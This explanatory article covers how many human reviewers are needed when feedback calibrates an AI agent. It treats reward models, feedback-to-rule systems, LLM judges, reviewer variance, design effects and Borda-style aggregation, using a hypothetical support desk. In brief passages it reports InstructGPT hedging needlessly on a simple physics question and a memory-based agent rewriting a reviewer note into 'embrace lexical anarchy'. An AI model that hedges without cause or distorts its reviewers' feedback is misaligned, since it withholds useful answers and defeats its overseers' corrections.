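# How many reviewers are needed before human feedback is used to calibrate an AI agent

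## How reviewers' feedback changes a model

Human feedback is a common way to adapt a large language model, a system that generates text by predicting likely next words, to the work its owners want done. Reviewers (also called annotators, labellers or raters in research papers) read and judge what the model produces, and a training run or a piece of software then changes the model's later behaviour to fit their judgements. Human feedback is also used to adapt AI agents, which are models that can act through software tools, for instance by looking up an order or issuing a refund. A label is one reviewer's recorded judgement of one item, which may be a single reply or a pair of replies to compare. A calibration loop is the repeated process of collecting labels and adjusting the agent to match them.

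Reviewers stand in for a target population, such as the company's managers, its customers or the wider public, or for a written policy that takes that population's place. If there are only a few reviewers, or one supplies most of the labels, their feedback can fit the agent to their personal tastes instead, because a label alone doesn't show whether it reflects a shared standard or a personal one.

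At a hypothetical company, an AI support agent answers emails about late parcels, refunds and faulty goods. Five employees review its replies. The team lead supplies 600 of every 1,000 labels, and the other four supply 100 each. The lead dislikes apologies because she thinks they sound weak, but her colleagues mostly like a short one.

### Changing the model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes those numbers in stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the stages for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model built to follow users' instructions. Reviewers ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so nine replies yield 36 comparisons,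 each with a winner and a loser. In the support case, the lead compares two drafts for a customer whose parcel is late and picks the one that opens with the new delivery date over the one that opens with an apology.

The comparisons then train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

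P(reviewer prefers A to B, given x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The gap between two scores is therefore the log odds that a reviewer will prefer the first reply. A gap of zero means an even chance, and a gap of 2.2 means the reviewer will choose the first reply about nine times in ten. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

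The formula doesn't account for who made each choice. Suppose two drafts differ only in whether they include an apology. The lead picks the plain draft 90% of the time, and her four colleagues, who prefer the apology, each pick the plain one 30% of the time. If she supplies 600 of 1,000 labels and they supply the other 400, the plain draft wins 540 of her comparisons and 120 of theirs, and the best-fitting gap is ln(660/340), or about 0.66 in its favour. If all five had contributed equally, the plain draft would have won only 42% of the comparisons, and the draft with the apology would have come out ahead by about 0.32.

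That one score reflects much besides quality. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF lists tone, length, taste, the reviewer's psychology and culture, and the interface the reviewer used. As Lambert's *Preference Data* points out, the winning reply is only better than the alternatives shown, and even when reviewers mark how strongly they prefer it, training usually keeps only the winner. A lead who found the apology slightly fussy and a lead who could not stand it would leave the same record.

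In the last stage, the agent's model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to favour replies that score well. A penalty, scaled by a number β, keeps the model close to its starting point. At the optimum, each reply's original probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is its score, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. With β at 0.1, a score gap of 0.66 multiplies the odds of the plain reply by roughly 760. An agent that used to apologise in nine out of ten late-parcel emails would then apologise in about one in 85. Real training stops short of the optimum, and a larger β weakens the effect. Still, a 66 to 34 split in the labels may not stay 66 to 34 in the replies the agent sends to all its customers.

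InstructGPT is an example of a model picking up a habit from its reviewers. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told reviewers to reward humility about what one knows. The habit came from the instructions rather than from one dominant reviewer, but it reached the model in the same way, through the reviewers' scores.

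Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It replaces r in the Bradley-Terry formula with β times the log of the ratio between a reply's new and old probabilities, and fits the model's weights directly to the comparisons. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) explains that this avoids the repeated search for a better-scoring model. DPO still doesn't account for which reviewer made each comparison, since the comparisons are pooled as before.

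### Changing the rules around the model

A company that rents its model from a supplier may have no access to the weights. It can still change the prompt, a store of lessons, a set of correction rules, or the automated evaluator that grades the agent's work. Some commercial products already store lessons from feedback.

*Agent Gym* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Cloud system tested on invoice processing. An expert reviews one case and explains in plain language what went wrong, and a language model drafts a rule from the explanation. Software then confirms that the rule fires on that case and looks for unintended matches in a sample of other cases. If it finds any, it has the rule narrowed, for up to three rounds. Once the expert approves the result, the rule applies from then on. The stated aim is for an agent to "learn from example of one". Only some cases need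 a second approval from a manager, although permanent changes to the agent's core rules need several people.

These checks catch a rule that applies to the wrong invoices, but they do not test whether a second expert would have written the rule. In the support company, one comment from the lead ("stop apologising, give the date") could become a standing rule by the end of the afternoon. An advantage of this route over retraining is that anyone can read the rule, see who approved it and delete it.

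A model can also apply a short comment more broadly than the reviewer intended. Stephan and colleagues found that models given a sentence of feedback in the prompt, such as a request to leave emojis out of emails to one's boss, applied it in contexts where it did not belong. Their training method cut this overgeneralisation by 30%. The study used models from 2024, and newer systems handle scope better. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) compiles corrections into short commands with conditions attached, and reports 96% compliance on eight scenarios that test whether a rule is applied only where it should be.

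In all 71 scenarios, which include customer support, the agent received corrections while working on one company and then faced a different one. It complied 95% of the time, against 55% when the software only retrieved passages from past sessions. The same team built the system and the benchmark, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Compliance means that the agent applied the correction, whoever gave it and whether or not anyone else wanted it. Adding a one-sentence reason to each command brought no gain and sometimes lowered compliance, because the model took the reason into account and occasionally didn't follow the command. The version that works best, commands without reasons, therefore gives the agent the least chance to detect that a rule is a matter of taste.

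When two people's rules conflict, Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system first follows the rule of whoever is using the agent, if that person is a party to the dispute. Otherwise, it follows the rule supported by a majority of corrections, and if there is no majority, it applies neither. The first test doesn't help when the user is a customer emailing a support desk, because the customer has never corrected the agent. The second test counts corrections rather than people, so a lead who has deleted six apologies outvotes four colleagues who each asked for an apology once. The agent in *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) settles conflicts by date, so the most recent reviewer decides. It writes its own notes after each critique, draws general rules from particular failures, and replaces older feedback with newer. For example, it replaced a note to avoid experimental language with one to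 "embrace lexical anarchy".

The automated evaluator, often called an LLM judge, is usually another language model that grades outputs. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) shows how personal choices can become the judge's written standards. A language model proposes principles that would explain each choice between two texts. Software then merges near-duplicates and tests how many recorded choices each principle reproduces, and the principles that reproduce the most become the judge's instructions. One trial used deliberately arbitrary tastes: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice-cream over raspberry. Thirty comparisons, ten for each taste, were enough to produce principles that often closely matched the originals. Real reviewers are less consistent than this artificial data, but the lead supplies far more than ten comparisons.

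Other methods fit the judge to human reviewers more directly. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) trains a small input, placed before the prompt, so that the judge labels the way its human reviewers do. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) remaps the judge's scores so that their distribution matches that of the human scores, without changing the judge itself. If most of the human scores come from the lead, both methods mostly match her standards, which the judge then applies to thousands of replies she never read.

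### Four ways to count reviewers

The support company could truthfully report that it has five reviewers. Three other counts describe the same loop, and people often confuse the counts.

| Count | Support company | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| People in the pool | 5 | How many different standards can enter at all |
| Each person's share of labels | Lead 60%, others 10% each | How far one standard outweighs the rest |
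| Reviewers per item | 1 | Whether anyone can see disagreement about a given reply |
| Reviewers per task type | 5 on late parcels, 1 on refunds | Whether one person sets the standard for a whole kind of work |

The number of reviewers, the number of labels per item and each reviewer's share of the labels can change independently. InstructGPT had about 40 contractors, but most comparisons received only one label because of cost. If the support company recruited twenty more people who gave five labels each, its headcount would rise to 25, but the lead's share would fall only to 55%. Adding a second reviewer to every late-parcel email would reveal disagreement about those emails but wouldn't change the feedback on refunds. Extra labels from the lead can't replace another person, because reviewers differ from one another in stable ways.

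### Agreement between reviewers

Raw agreement is the percentage of items on which two reviewers give the same label. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% among the reviewers who produced InstructGPT's training data, and 77.3% among a separate group who did not. Two people who picked at random between two replies would agree half the time, so chance-corrected measures subtract the agreement that luck would produce. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

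κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance agreement is 50%, raw agreement of 72.6% gives a kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The correction matters more when one answer dominates. Two reviewers who each approve 90% of replies would agree 82% of the time by chance, so raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha make similar corrections for more than two reviewers. All three measures require at least two labels on the same item, so the support company cannot calculate them.

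Reviewers can also agree highly because they share a mistake or have learned to copy the lead. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found a similar problem among automated judges. Clearer wording in the scoring guide raised the judges' agreement with one another but not with humans.

### Whose judgement the reviewers stand for

An idiosyncratic preference is a stable taste that the target population does not share. Whether the lead's dislike of apologies is idiosyncratic therefore depends on the target population, which companies seldom specify. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that reviewers may have, each with its own target.

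In the first role, extension, reviewers apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. The designers may overrule them freely, and should choose reviewers who judge as they would. If the support company's managers also want no apologies, the lead is doing her job and her four colleagues are not. One well-briefed reviewer might be enough for tone, and a panel of customers could move the model further from what the managers want.

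Reviewers in the second role give evidence about facts or a community's preferences. Whether a reply states the refund deadline correctly is a question of fact. It calls for a few people who know the refund terms, and agreement between them is a sensible check. Whether customers find a reply courteous is a question about preferences, and the lead's opinion is one data point. The company would need a cross-section of customers, or people with a proven sense of what customers think. Coyne advises against agreement scores for preferences, because a divided population should produce divided labels, and recommends keeping the percentage on each side instead of the majority verdict.

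The third role is authority. Reviewers' decisions bind the designers because of who the reviewers are, much as a small legislature's would. Coyne argues that no single reviewer has this authority. It requires a random or representative group and the organisation's consent to follow that group's decisions. Coyne's example is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Five employees of a parcel company could not settle that question for the public, even if they agreed on every label.

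Combining approaches can defeat their purpose. For example, if a company recruits a representative panel and then removes members who disagree with its managers, the panel loses the independence that gave it its standing. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because Ouyang and colleagues said they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. But in the same passage, they said that the preferences of contractors and OpenAI's customers also shaped the model, so the process was more mixed than the label suggests.

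Coyne proposes splitting feedback by dimension and giving each dimension its own reviewers. The argument is philosophical, supported by a reading of published pipelines, and doesn't specify how many reviewers each dimension needs. Some cases are also hard to assign to a single dimension. Coyne leaves style mainly to the designers, since a company has a legitimate interest in how its model talks, but allows that customers' preferences may count as evidence. An apology to someone whose new heater has scorched the carpet is partly house style and partly ordinary courtesy, which customers are better placed to judge. The support company needs to decide which of the two its reviewers should judge before it can tell whether five people are too few or one is enough.

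## Why more labels do not replace more reviewers

Suppose the support company decides that apologies are a matter of courtesy, which its customers should settle. The budget covers 3,000 labels, each a choice between a draft with an apology and one without. The company could ask three randomly chosen customers for 1,000 labels each, or thirty for 100 each. Asking thirty will typically give an estimate about three times closer to what customers in general prefer.

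The usual theory of reward models leaves this difference out. Its central assumption, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) state in *How Humans Help LLMs*, is that each label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. They remark that the field has relied on this assumption widely and "unconsciously". If it holds and a share p of the population prefers the plain draft, an estimate of p from N labels has a variance of p(1 − p)/N, as *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves. With p at 60% and 3,000 labels, the standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the truth) would be 0.9 percentage points. That figure is right if 3,000 customers give one label each, but it is too small by a factor of ten if three customers give 1,000 each, even if their tastes differ only modestly.

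### What a label contains

Score a label 1 if the reviewer picks the plain draft and 0 if not. Each label then splits into four parts:

label = average standard + item effect + reviewer effect + residual

The average standard is the rate at which the target population picks the plain draft. The item effect comes from the email, since more people want an apology for a lost wedding present than for socks that arrive a day late. The reviewer effect is one person's stable preference for or against plain drafts. The residual covers everything else, such as a lapse of attention or a dislike of one phrase. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) fits a model of this form to ratings of conversations, with separate effects for dialogues and annotators.

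Now hold the set of emails fixed and give every reviewer a similar mix of them. The item effects then shift every reviewer's average by the same amount, which leaves two sources of error. Averaging independent quantities divides their variance (the mean squared distance from their average) by how many of them there are. A panel of R reviewers who give N labels between them has R reviewer effects and N residuals, so:

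error variance = (reviewer variance / R) + (residual variance / N)

When a customer labels a thousandth email, the label has a new residual but the same lean as that customer's earlier labels. More labels from the same people therefore shrink the second term but not the first.

If the two variances are scaled to sum to 1, the intra-reviewer correlation, ρ, is the variance that comes from stable differences between reviewers. The table uses ρ = 0.1.

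| Reviewers | Labels each | Total labels | Reviewer term | Residual term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.0333 | 0.0003 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.0333 | 0.00003 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 0.0033 | 0.0003 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 0.0033 | 0.0030 | 0.08 |

The standard error is the square root of the error variance, measured here in standard deviations of a single label. For a fairly even yes-or-no choice, one standard deviation is about 50 percentage points, so a standard error of 0.18 means 9 points and 0.06 means 3. Thirty people with ten labels each give a smaller standard error than three people with 10,000 each, with a hundredth as many labels.

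The two terms are equal when each reviewer has given (1 − ρ)/ρ labels, which is nine if ρ is 0.1. After nine labels, a reviewer has supplied half the information they can ever supply about the population's view of that question.

This limit applies to a single question, but a reward model learns about many things at once. If the 3,000 labels were split evenly across 50 unrelated questions of style, each question would get 60 labels, and its standard error would be 0.22 with three reviewers and 0.14 with thirty. Both panels would gain from more labels, though the larger panel would gain more. Extra labels also let the company cover kinds of email that nobody has reviewed yet. They add little only once each reviewer's leaning on a question is clear.

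### Effective labels

Survey statisticians have long faced the same problem with people they sample in groups, such as residents of one village. Leslie Kish named the standard correction the design effect in 1965. It is the factor by which grouping inflates the error variance, compared with drawing a fresh person for every label. Multiplying the error variance above by N, and writing m for the number of labels per reviewer, gives mρ + (1 − ρ), or:

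design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The number of effective labels is the number of independent labels that would give the same precision, and it equals the total number of labels divided by the design effect. At 1,000 labels per reviewer, the design effect is 100.9, so the three customers' 3,000 labels are equivalent to about 30 independent ones. At 100 labels per reviewer, the design effect is 10.9, so the thirty customers' 3,000 labels are equivalent to about 275. As the number of labels per reviewer grows, the number of effective labels approaches a ceiling of R/ρ, which is 30 for three reviewers and 10 for one.

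Other fields have similar rules. *Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to playing recorded calls to primates, warns that testing one animal 20 times with each of two calls gives a sample size of one.

The same ceiling applies when a company tries to make up for missing reviewers by asking an LLM judge for several opinions. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings per item from various language models on the VerifyBench benchmark. Depending on the model and the prompt, the ten were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. For the model whose ratings were most correlated, going from ten ratings to twenty would raise the figure from 1.116 to 1.123.

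### How much reviewers differ

The value of 0.1 for ρ is an illustration, and a company should measure its own. In the support company, the five employees' rates of picking the plain draft (90% for the lead, 30% for each colleague) average 42%, with a variance of 0.058. A yes-or-no label that is "yes" 42% of the time has a total variance of 0.42 × 0.58, or 0.244, so ρ for apologies is 0.058/0.244, or about 0.24. The same five people might differ far less over whether a reply states the right refund deadline, so ρ depends on the question as well as the panel.

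This calculation requires a record of who gave each label. If five employees each picked the plain draft 42% of the time, their pooled total would match that of the actual five, but ρ would be zero. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that, without annotator information, no M-estimator (one of a broad family of statistical methods that includes maximum likelihood) can reliably recover the variance between annotators, however much data it has. A company that removes reviewers' names before storing the labels therefore can't use them to work out how many reviewers it needs, unless it replaces the names with pseudonymous codes.

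Survey interviewers are a rough comparison for reviewers. According to *Interviewer effects on abortion reporting*, the interviewer usually accounts for less than 2% of the variance in answers to face-to-face surveys, though the share ranges from 1% to 12% and is higher for sensitive and complex questions. In a Zambian trial that randomly assigned 16 interviewers to 965 sex workers, *The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers* found shares above 15% for most topics, with the lowest for simple or demographic questions. Reviewers give their own opinions instead of recording someone else's answers, so on matters of taste they probably differ at least as much as interviewers do.

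*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) measured the variances in a small panel of raters. Eight language models summarized each of 290 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis, and three fluent Bangla speakers rated how well the emojis captured the sentence's emotion. Every speaker rated every model on every sentence, for a total of 6,960 ratings. The three speakers' average ratings were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35 on a five-point scale.

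A gap like that would not by itself change which model came first, since a generous rater is generous to all eight. The same holds for comparisons, where a harsh reviewer still has to pick a winner. The damage comes from raters who favour different models, and these three did. Sadab and Sakhawat measured the reliability of the ranking with a coefficient that runs from 0 to 1:

G = model variance / (model variance + model-by-rater variance / R + terms that shrink with more sentences)

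The middle term in the denominator falls only as R, the number of raters, rises. With three raters, the study had a G of 0.34. It would have needed 27 raters to reach the conventional threshold of 0.8, and with only three, no number of sentences would have been enough. When Sadab and Sakhawat left out one rater at a time, the top-ranked model changed in two of the three cases, and one model's rank ranged from first to last.

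Emoji ratings are unusually subjective, and three people give only a rough idea of how much raters vary. The figure of 27 may also be too low. The raters disagreed about the models by more than the models' average scores differed, so the data do not establish a real difference for a larger panel to detect.

A conventional test that treats each sentence as a separate piece of evidence found significant differences in 19 of the 28 possible pairs of models, but a test that treats each rater as one piece of evidence found none. Similarly, when *Who and What?* (2026) reproduced a 2023 analysis of POPQUORN, a dataset of human annotations, every significant effect disappeared once the statistical model allowed for differences between annotators. A team that tests a newly calibrated agent on thousands of labels from a handful of people can easily make the same mistake of counting each label as separate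 evidence.

### The smallest panel for a given error

When labels are plentiful, the residual term is close to zero and the error variance is about ρ/R. Setting this equal to the square of the error the company will accept gives a floor on the number of reviewers:

R ≈ ρ / (target error)²

The table gives the minimum number of reviewers for several values of ρ, rounded up. The percentages in the headings are the target error converted for a yes-or-no question whose answers split fairly evenly.

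| ρ | Target error 0.2 (10 points) | Target error 0.1 (5 points) | Target error 0.05 (2.5 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.15 | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| 0.24 | 6 | 24 | 96 |

Halving the target error quadruples the number of reviewers needed. The target is one standard error, and a 95% margin is about twice as wide, so a company that wants to be fairly sure of landing within 10 points of its customers' view would use the middle column. That column gives two reviewers when ρ is 0.02 and 24 when ρ is 0.24, so judging whether a panel is large enough requires knowing ρ as well as the headcount.

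These floors assume that the reviewers stand for a very large population. If the target population is itself a small team, each member who reviews leaves one fewer whose taste is unknown. For a team of P people, the reviewer term becomes (ρ/R)(1 − R/P), and the floor becomes:

R ≈ R₀ / (1 + R₀/P), where R₀ = ρ / (target error)²

Suppose the agent should follow the judgement of twelve support managers, with ρ at 0.1 and a target error of 0.1. R₀ is 10 and the corrected floor is 5.5, so six randomly chosen managers are enough. If all twelve review equally, the reviewer term is zero. If a single designer owns the standard, as might happen in the role Coyne calls extension, the population is one person and that designer is the only reviewer needed. The correction does not help a company that reviews with its whole support team but wants to please its customers, because P is then the number of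 customers.

### When one reviewer gives most of the labels

So far every reviewer has contributed equally. If reviewer j gives a share wⱼ of the labels, the pooled average counts that person's lean with weight wⱼ, and its variance with weight wⱼ². The reviewer term becomes ρ times the sum of the squared shares. An equal panel of R people has a reviewer term of ρ/R, so an unequal panel has the same reviewer error as an equal panel of this size:

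effective number of reviewers = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_R²)

If one of ten reviewers gives 60% of the labels and the other nine split the rest equally, each of the nine gives about 4.4%. The squared shares sum to 0.36 + 0.018, or 0.378, so the effective number of reviewers is about 2.6. Splitting the remaining 40% among more reviewers can never raise the effective number above 2.8, because the first reviewer's share still contributes 0.36 to the sum.

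By the same formula, the support company's five reviewers count as 2.5. Adding twenty recruits with five labels each would raise that only to 3.0. Deleting 500 of the lead's 600 labels at random would help more, because it would leave all five reviewers with 100 labels each. With ρ at 0.1, the standard error of the average would fall from 0.20 to 0.15, even though the company would have 500 labels instead of 1,000.

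Equal shares matter even when everyone in the target population reviews. If the agent only has to suit the five employees, their equal average has no reviewer error. But if the lead supplies 60% of the labels, the pooled average still differs from that equal average by about 0.14.

### Missing groups and wrong majorities

A panel can estimate an average well and still contain nobody from a particular group. Suppose 10% of customers read English as a second language and find clipped replies rude. The chance that R random reviewers all fall outside this group is 0.9^R. To have a 95% chance of including at least one member, the company needs 0.9^R to be at most 0.05, which takes 29 reviewers. For a group that makes up 5% of customers, it needs 59.

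One such reviewer on a panel of 29 makes it possible to notice the problem, but ordinary pooled training gives that person's labels about 3% of the weight.

A panel can also misjudge what most customers prefer. Suppose 60% of customers prefer the apology and 40% the plain draft, and each reviewer always votes for the one they prefer. A panel of three random reviewers will favour the plain draft if at least two of them come from the 40%, which has a probability of 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or about 35%.

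| Random reviewers | Chance of missing a 10% group | Chance that the majority contradicts a 60/40 population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% |
| 3 | 73% | 35% |
| 5 | 59% | 32% |
| 11 | 31% | 25% |
| 29 | 5% | 14% |
| 41 | 1% | 10% |

Neither calculation includes the number of labels. When customers split 60 to 40 between two styles, three reviewers give the wrong majority 35% of the time, even if each answers the same question a thousand times. The percentages in the second column fall slowly as reviewers are added, so a company that only wants to know which style most customers prefer may need about 40 reviewers at that split. It needs fewer when opinion is more lopsided. If 90% of customers prefer the apology, three reviewers give the wrong majority only 3% of the time.

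Unequal shares of the labels harm a majority vote more than an average. The lead gave 60% of the labels, so if everyone judges consistently, the pooled majority is her view. The chance that it contradicts the population is then 40%, the same as for a panel of one. The effective number of 2.5 describes how far the company's average is likely to be off, but it overstates the reliability of a majority vote.

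### Guarantees from learning theory

A reward model does more than estimate one rate, so a theory of learning from preferences might give a more hopeful answer. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats language model training as a case of political representation, like a jury or a legislature. In its model, a population holds views on a very large number of yes-or-no issues. A mechanism must choose a policy that answers every issue, using only a sample of person-issue pairs, each recording one person's preference on one issue.

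The theorem depends on how flexible the available policies are, which Qiu measures by their Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of issues on which the policies can produce every possible combination of answers. If the only choices are "always apologise" and "never apologise", the VC dimension is 1. If the company can decide separately whether to apologise in each of ten types of email, the VC dimension is 10.

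Let d be the VC dimension, ε the error the company will accept and δ the acceptable chance of failure. Qiu's theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every available policy agrees with the population at a rate within ε of its rate of agreement with the sample, provided that:

number of pairs ≥ (c/ε²) × d × (log d + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here c is a fixed constant that Qiu does not specify, so the formula shows how the required number of labels grows but not what that number is. When the requirement is met, the policy that matches the most labels comes within 2ε of the best policy available. More flexible policies need more labels because they can fit chance patterns in a sample.

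The condition can count pairs without counting people because Qiu's model draws each issue at random and then draws a new person from the population to answer it. When three customers label 1,000 emails each, the emails may be random, but each customer's 1,000 pairs share that customer's lean. The pairs are no longer independent draws from the population, so the theorem does not apply to them.

The theorem still applies to the three customers themselves as a population. If each label comes from one of the three at random, the pairs are independent draws from that population, and the bound guarantees that the chosen policy will suit those three. Qiu's proof starts from a population of one person, where the result reduces to the ordinary theory of learning from examples. More labels from a small pool therefore produce a model that fits the pool more closely, whether or not its members resemble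 anyone else.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derive a bound for data in which each person gives many labels. It concerns the gap between a reward model's average loss on its training labels and its average loss across the whole population, where loss measures how badly the model predicts choices on a scale from 0 to 1. With R reviewers and m labels each, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than:

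(1/3R) × [g + √(g² + 18gR(W/m + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

W is the average variance of the loss within one person's labels, and B is the variance of the average loss between people. Increasing the number of labels per reviewer, m, shrinks W/m but does not change B. With a fixed number of reviewers, R, the bound therefore approaches a value above zero as m grows. The bound falls to zero as R grows, even with one label per person.

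With plausible inputs of δ = 0.05 and a total variance of 0.25, a tenth of it between people, the bound is 0.89 for three reviewers with 1,000 labels each and 0.13 for thirty reviewers with 100 labels each. The scale only goes up to 1, so a bound of 0.89 guarantees almost nothing. These bounds cover the worst case, and the actual gap is usually smaller. The formula also assumes that the model was chosen before anyone saw the data. A second version, for a model fitted to the data, adds a penalty for the model's flexibility, much as Qiu's does, and depends on the number of reviewers in the same way.

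Barreto and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget of labels works best with one label per person, but accept that this may not be feasible. Recruiting and briefing each reviewer costs money, so it is cheaper to have one person read the refund policy and judge a hundred replies than to have a hundred people read it and judge one each. Thirty people giving ten labels each already provide most of the benefit, as the first table showed.

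### Bias in who joins the panel

All these calculations assume that reviewers are a random sample of the people they stand for. Often they are whoever was available. If the source of reviewers leans one way as a group, the typical squared error has a third part:

squared error = (recruitment bias)² + ρ/R + (1 − ρ)/N

Suppose the company recruits customers through a pop-up that appears after a successful chat, and these satisfied customers pick the plain draft 10 percentage points more often than customers as a whole. The bias is about 0.2 in the units used above. With 3,000 labels in total, the typical error is 0.27 for three such reviewers, 0.21 for thirty, and still 0.20 for 3,000 reviewers who give one label each.

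A larger pool of reviewers reduces random error but not recruitment bias. It can even do harm by making the company more confident in a biased estimate. With thirty reviewers from the pop-up, the 95% margin is about 6 points either side of an estimate that is, on average, 10 points off.

Bias can also arise after recruitment. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that long stretches of stressful work may change what reviewers prefer, for example by leading people who spend their days on distressing material to reward warmer replies. If each reviewer's judgements varied independently with mood around their normal level, averaging would remove most of the effect. A lasting shift in one direction would survive averaging and bias the reward model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not yet shown that such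 shifts occur.

Shared conditions can also make reviewers' errors correlated, which lowers the number of independent opinions. The design effect applies here too, with reviewers in place of labels. If the leans of any two reviewers have a correlation of 0.2, perhaps because the same team lead trained them all, then thirty equal reviewers count as 30/(1 + 29 × 0.2), or about 4.4, independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers with the same training would never raise that figure above five.

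In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Liu, Shi and Sun ask whether a reward model should estimate an average preference, a subgroup's or an individual's before they ask how to fit the model. For the support company, the answer determines where to look for the next reviewer. If it wants the average customer's view, it has to recruit some of the customers who never see the pop-up, including those whose chats went badly.

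## How combining judgements favours some reviewers over others

Suppose the support company has several hundred randomly chosen customers each compare the same number of drafts, so no individual dominates and every sizeable group has its fair share of the labels. The agent can still serve some of them badly, because a single reward model has to turn all their preferences into one score per reply.

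### Disagreement under a single score

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a reviewer's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as the reviewer's identity. One example in the paper is a college admissions assistant whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most of these users would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US subsidy for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. This slightly improves the replies for the majority, but poorer students lose advice they need to afford college.

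The support company could make the same mistake with emails about faulty kettles. Suppose 80% of its customers are happy to phone and 20% cannot, because they are deaf, live abroad or work while the lines are open. The agent can reply with a phone number, a phone number and a link to a web form, or full written instructions. The invented scores below show how much each group values each reply. Of any two replies, each customer always picks the one they value more.

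| Reply | Can phone (80%) | Cannot phone (20%) | Comparisons won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 3 | 0 | 80% | 2.4 |
| Number and form | 2 | 5 | 50% | 2.6 |
| Written instructions | 1 | 10 | 20% | 2.8 |

The last two columns rank the replies in opposite orders. Written instructions have the highest average score because they matter so much to the customers who need them, but they lose 80% of their comparisons. The comparisons do not record that the phone number was useless to those customers.

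Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks replies by their Borda count, shown in the "comparisons won" column. A reply's Borda count is its average win rate against the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival ranked below it.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives a short proof that the result also holds for DPO. Training stops adjusting a reply's score only when the reply's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual win rate. Since a higher score means a higher predicted win rate, the scores and the win rates rank the replies in the same order. For the kettle emails, the best-fitting scores are about 0.97, 0 and −0.97. They imply that the phone number beats the form 73% of the time and the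 written instructions 87% of the time. Both predictions are wrong, but their average is 80%, which is the phone number's actual win rate.

Recruiting more customers would not change this outcome, because the minority is already present in the right proportion and still loses.

A Borda count can also favour a reply that no one strongly prefers. In one example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries narrowly win, although their average score is the lowest.

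The winner also depends on which alternatives the company generated. In another example from the paper, when a third reply's share of the sampled drafts rises from 2% to 4%, the top-ranked reply switches from one group's favourite to the other's, although nobody's preferences have changed. The paper also estimated preferences from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing the mix of alternatives could change the order of the answers for 306 of them and the top answer for 136. Survey answers differ from chatbot replies, so those frequencies are only a rough guide.

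Siththaranjan and colleagues add that reviewers can gain by misreporting their preferences. Under a Borda count, a reviewer can help their favourite by voting against its closest rival, even when they quite like the rival.

One remedy is to ask for numerical scores instead of choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to these scores by least-squares regression learns the average score, so it would put the written instructions first. But people use rating scales differently, as the three emoji raters did, and a customer who gives everything a 1 or a 10 would have more influence than one who stays between 4 and 6.

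### What it takes to learn the average from comparisons

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that a single agent for everyone should aim for the highest average score across types of user. It proves that anonymous comparisons cannot reliably show which reply has the highest average score, however many the company collects. In one imaginary customer base, every customer picks the plain draft over the apology 56.2% of the time. In another, 80% of customers pick it 70% of the time, and the other 20% pick it 1% of the time. The pooled result is 56.2% in both cases, but under the Bradley-Terry formula the average gap in score is 0.25 in favour of the plain draft in the first customer base and 0.24 against it in the second.

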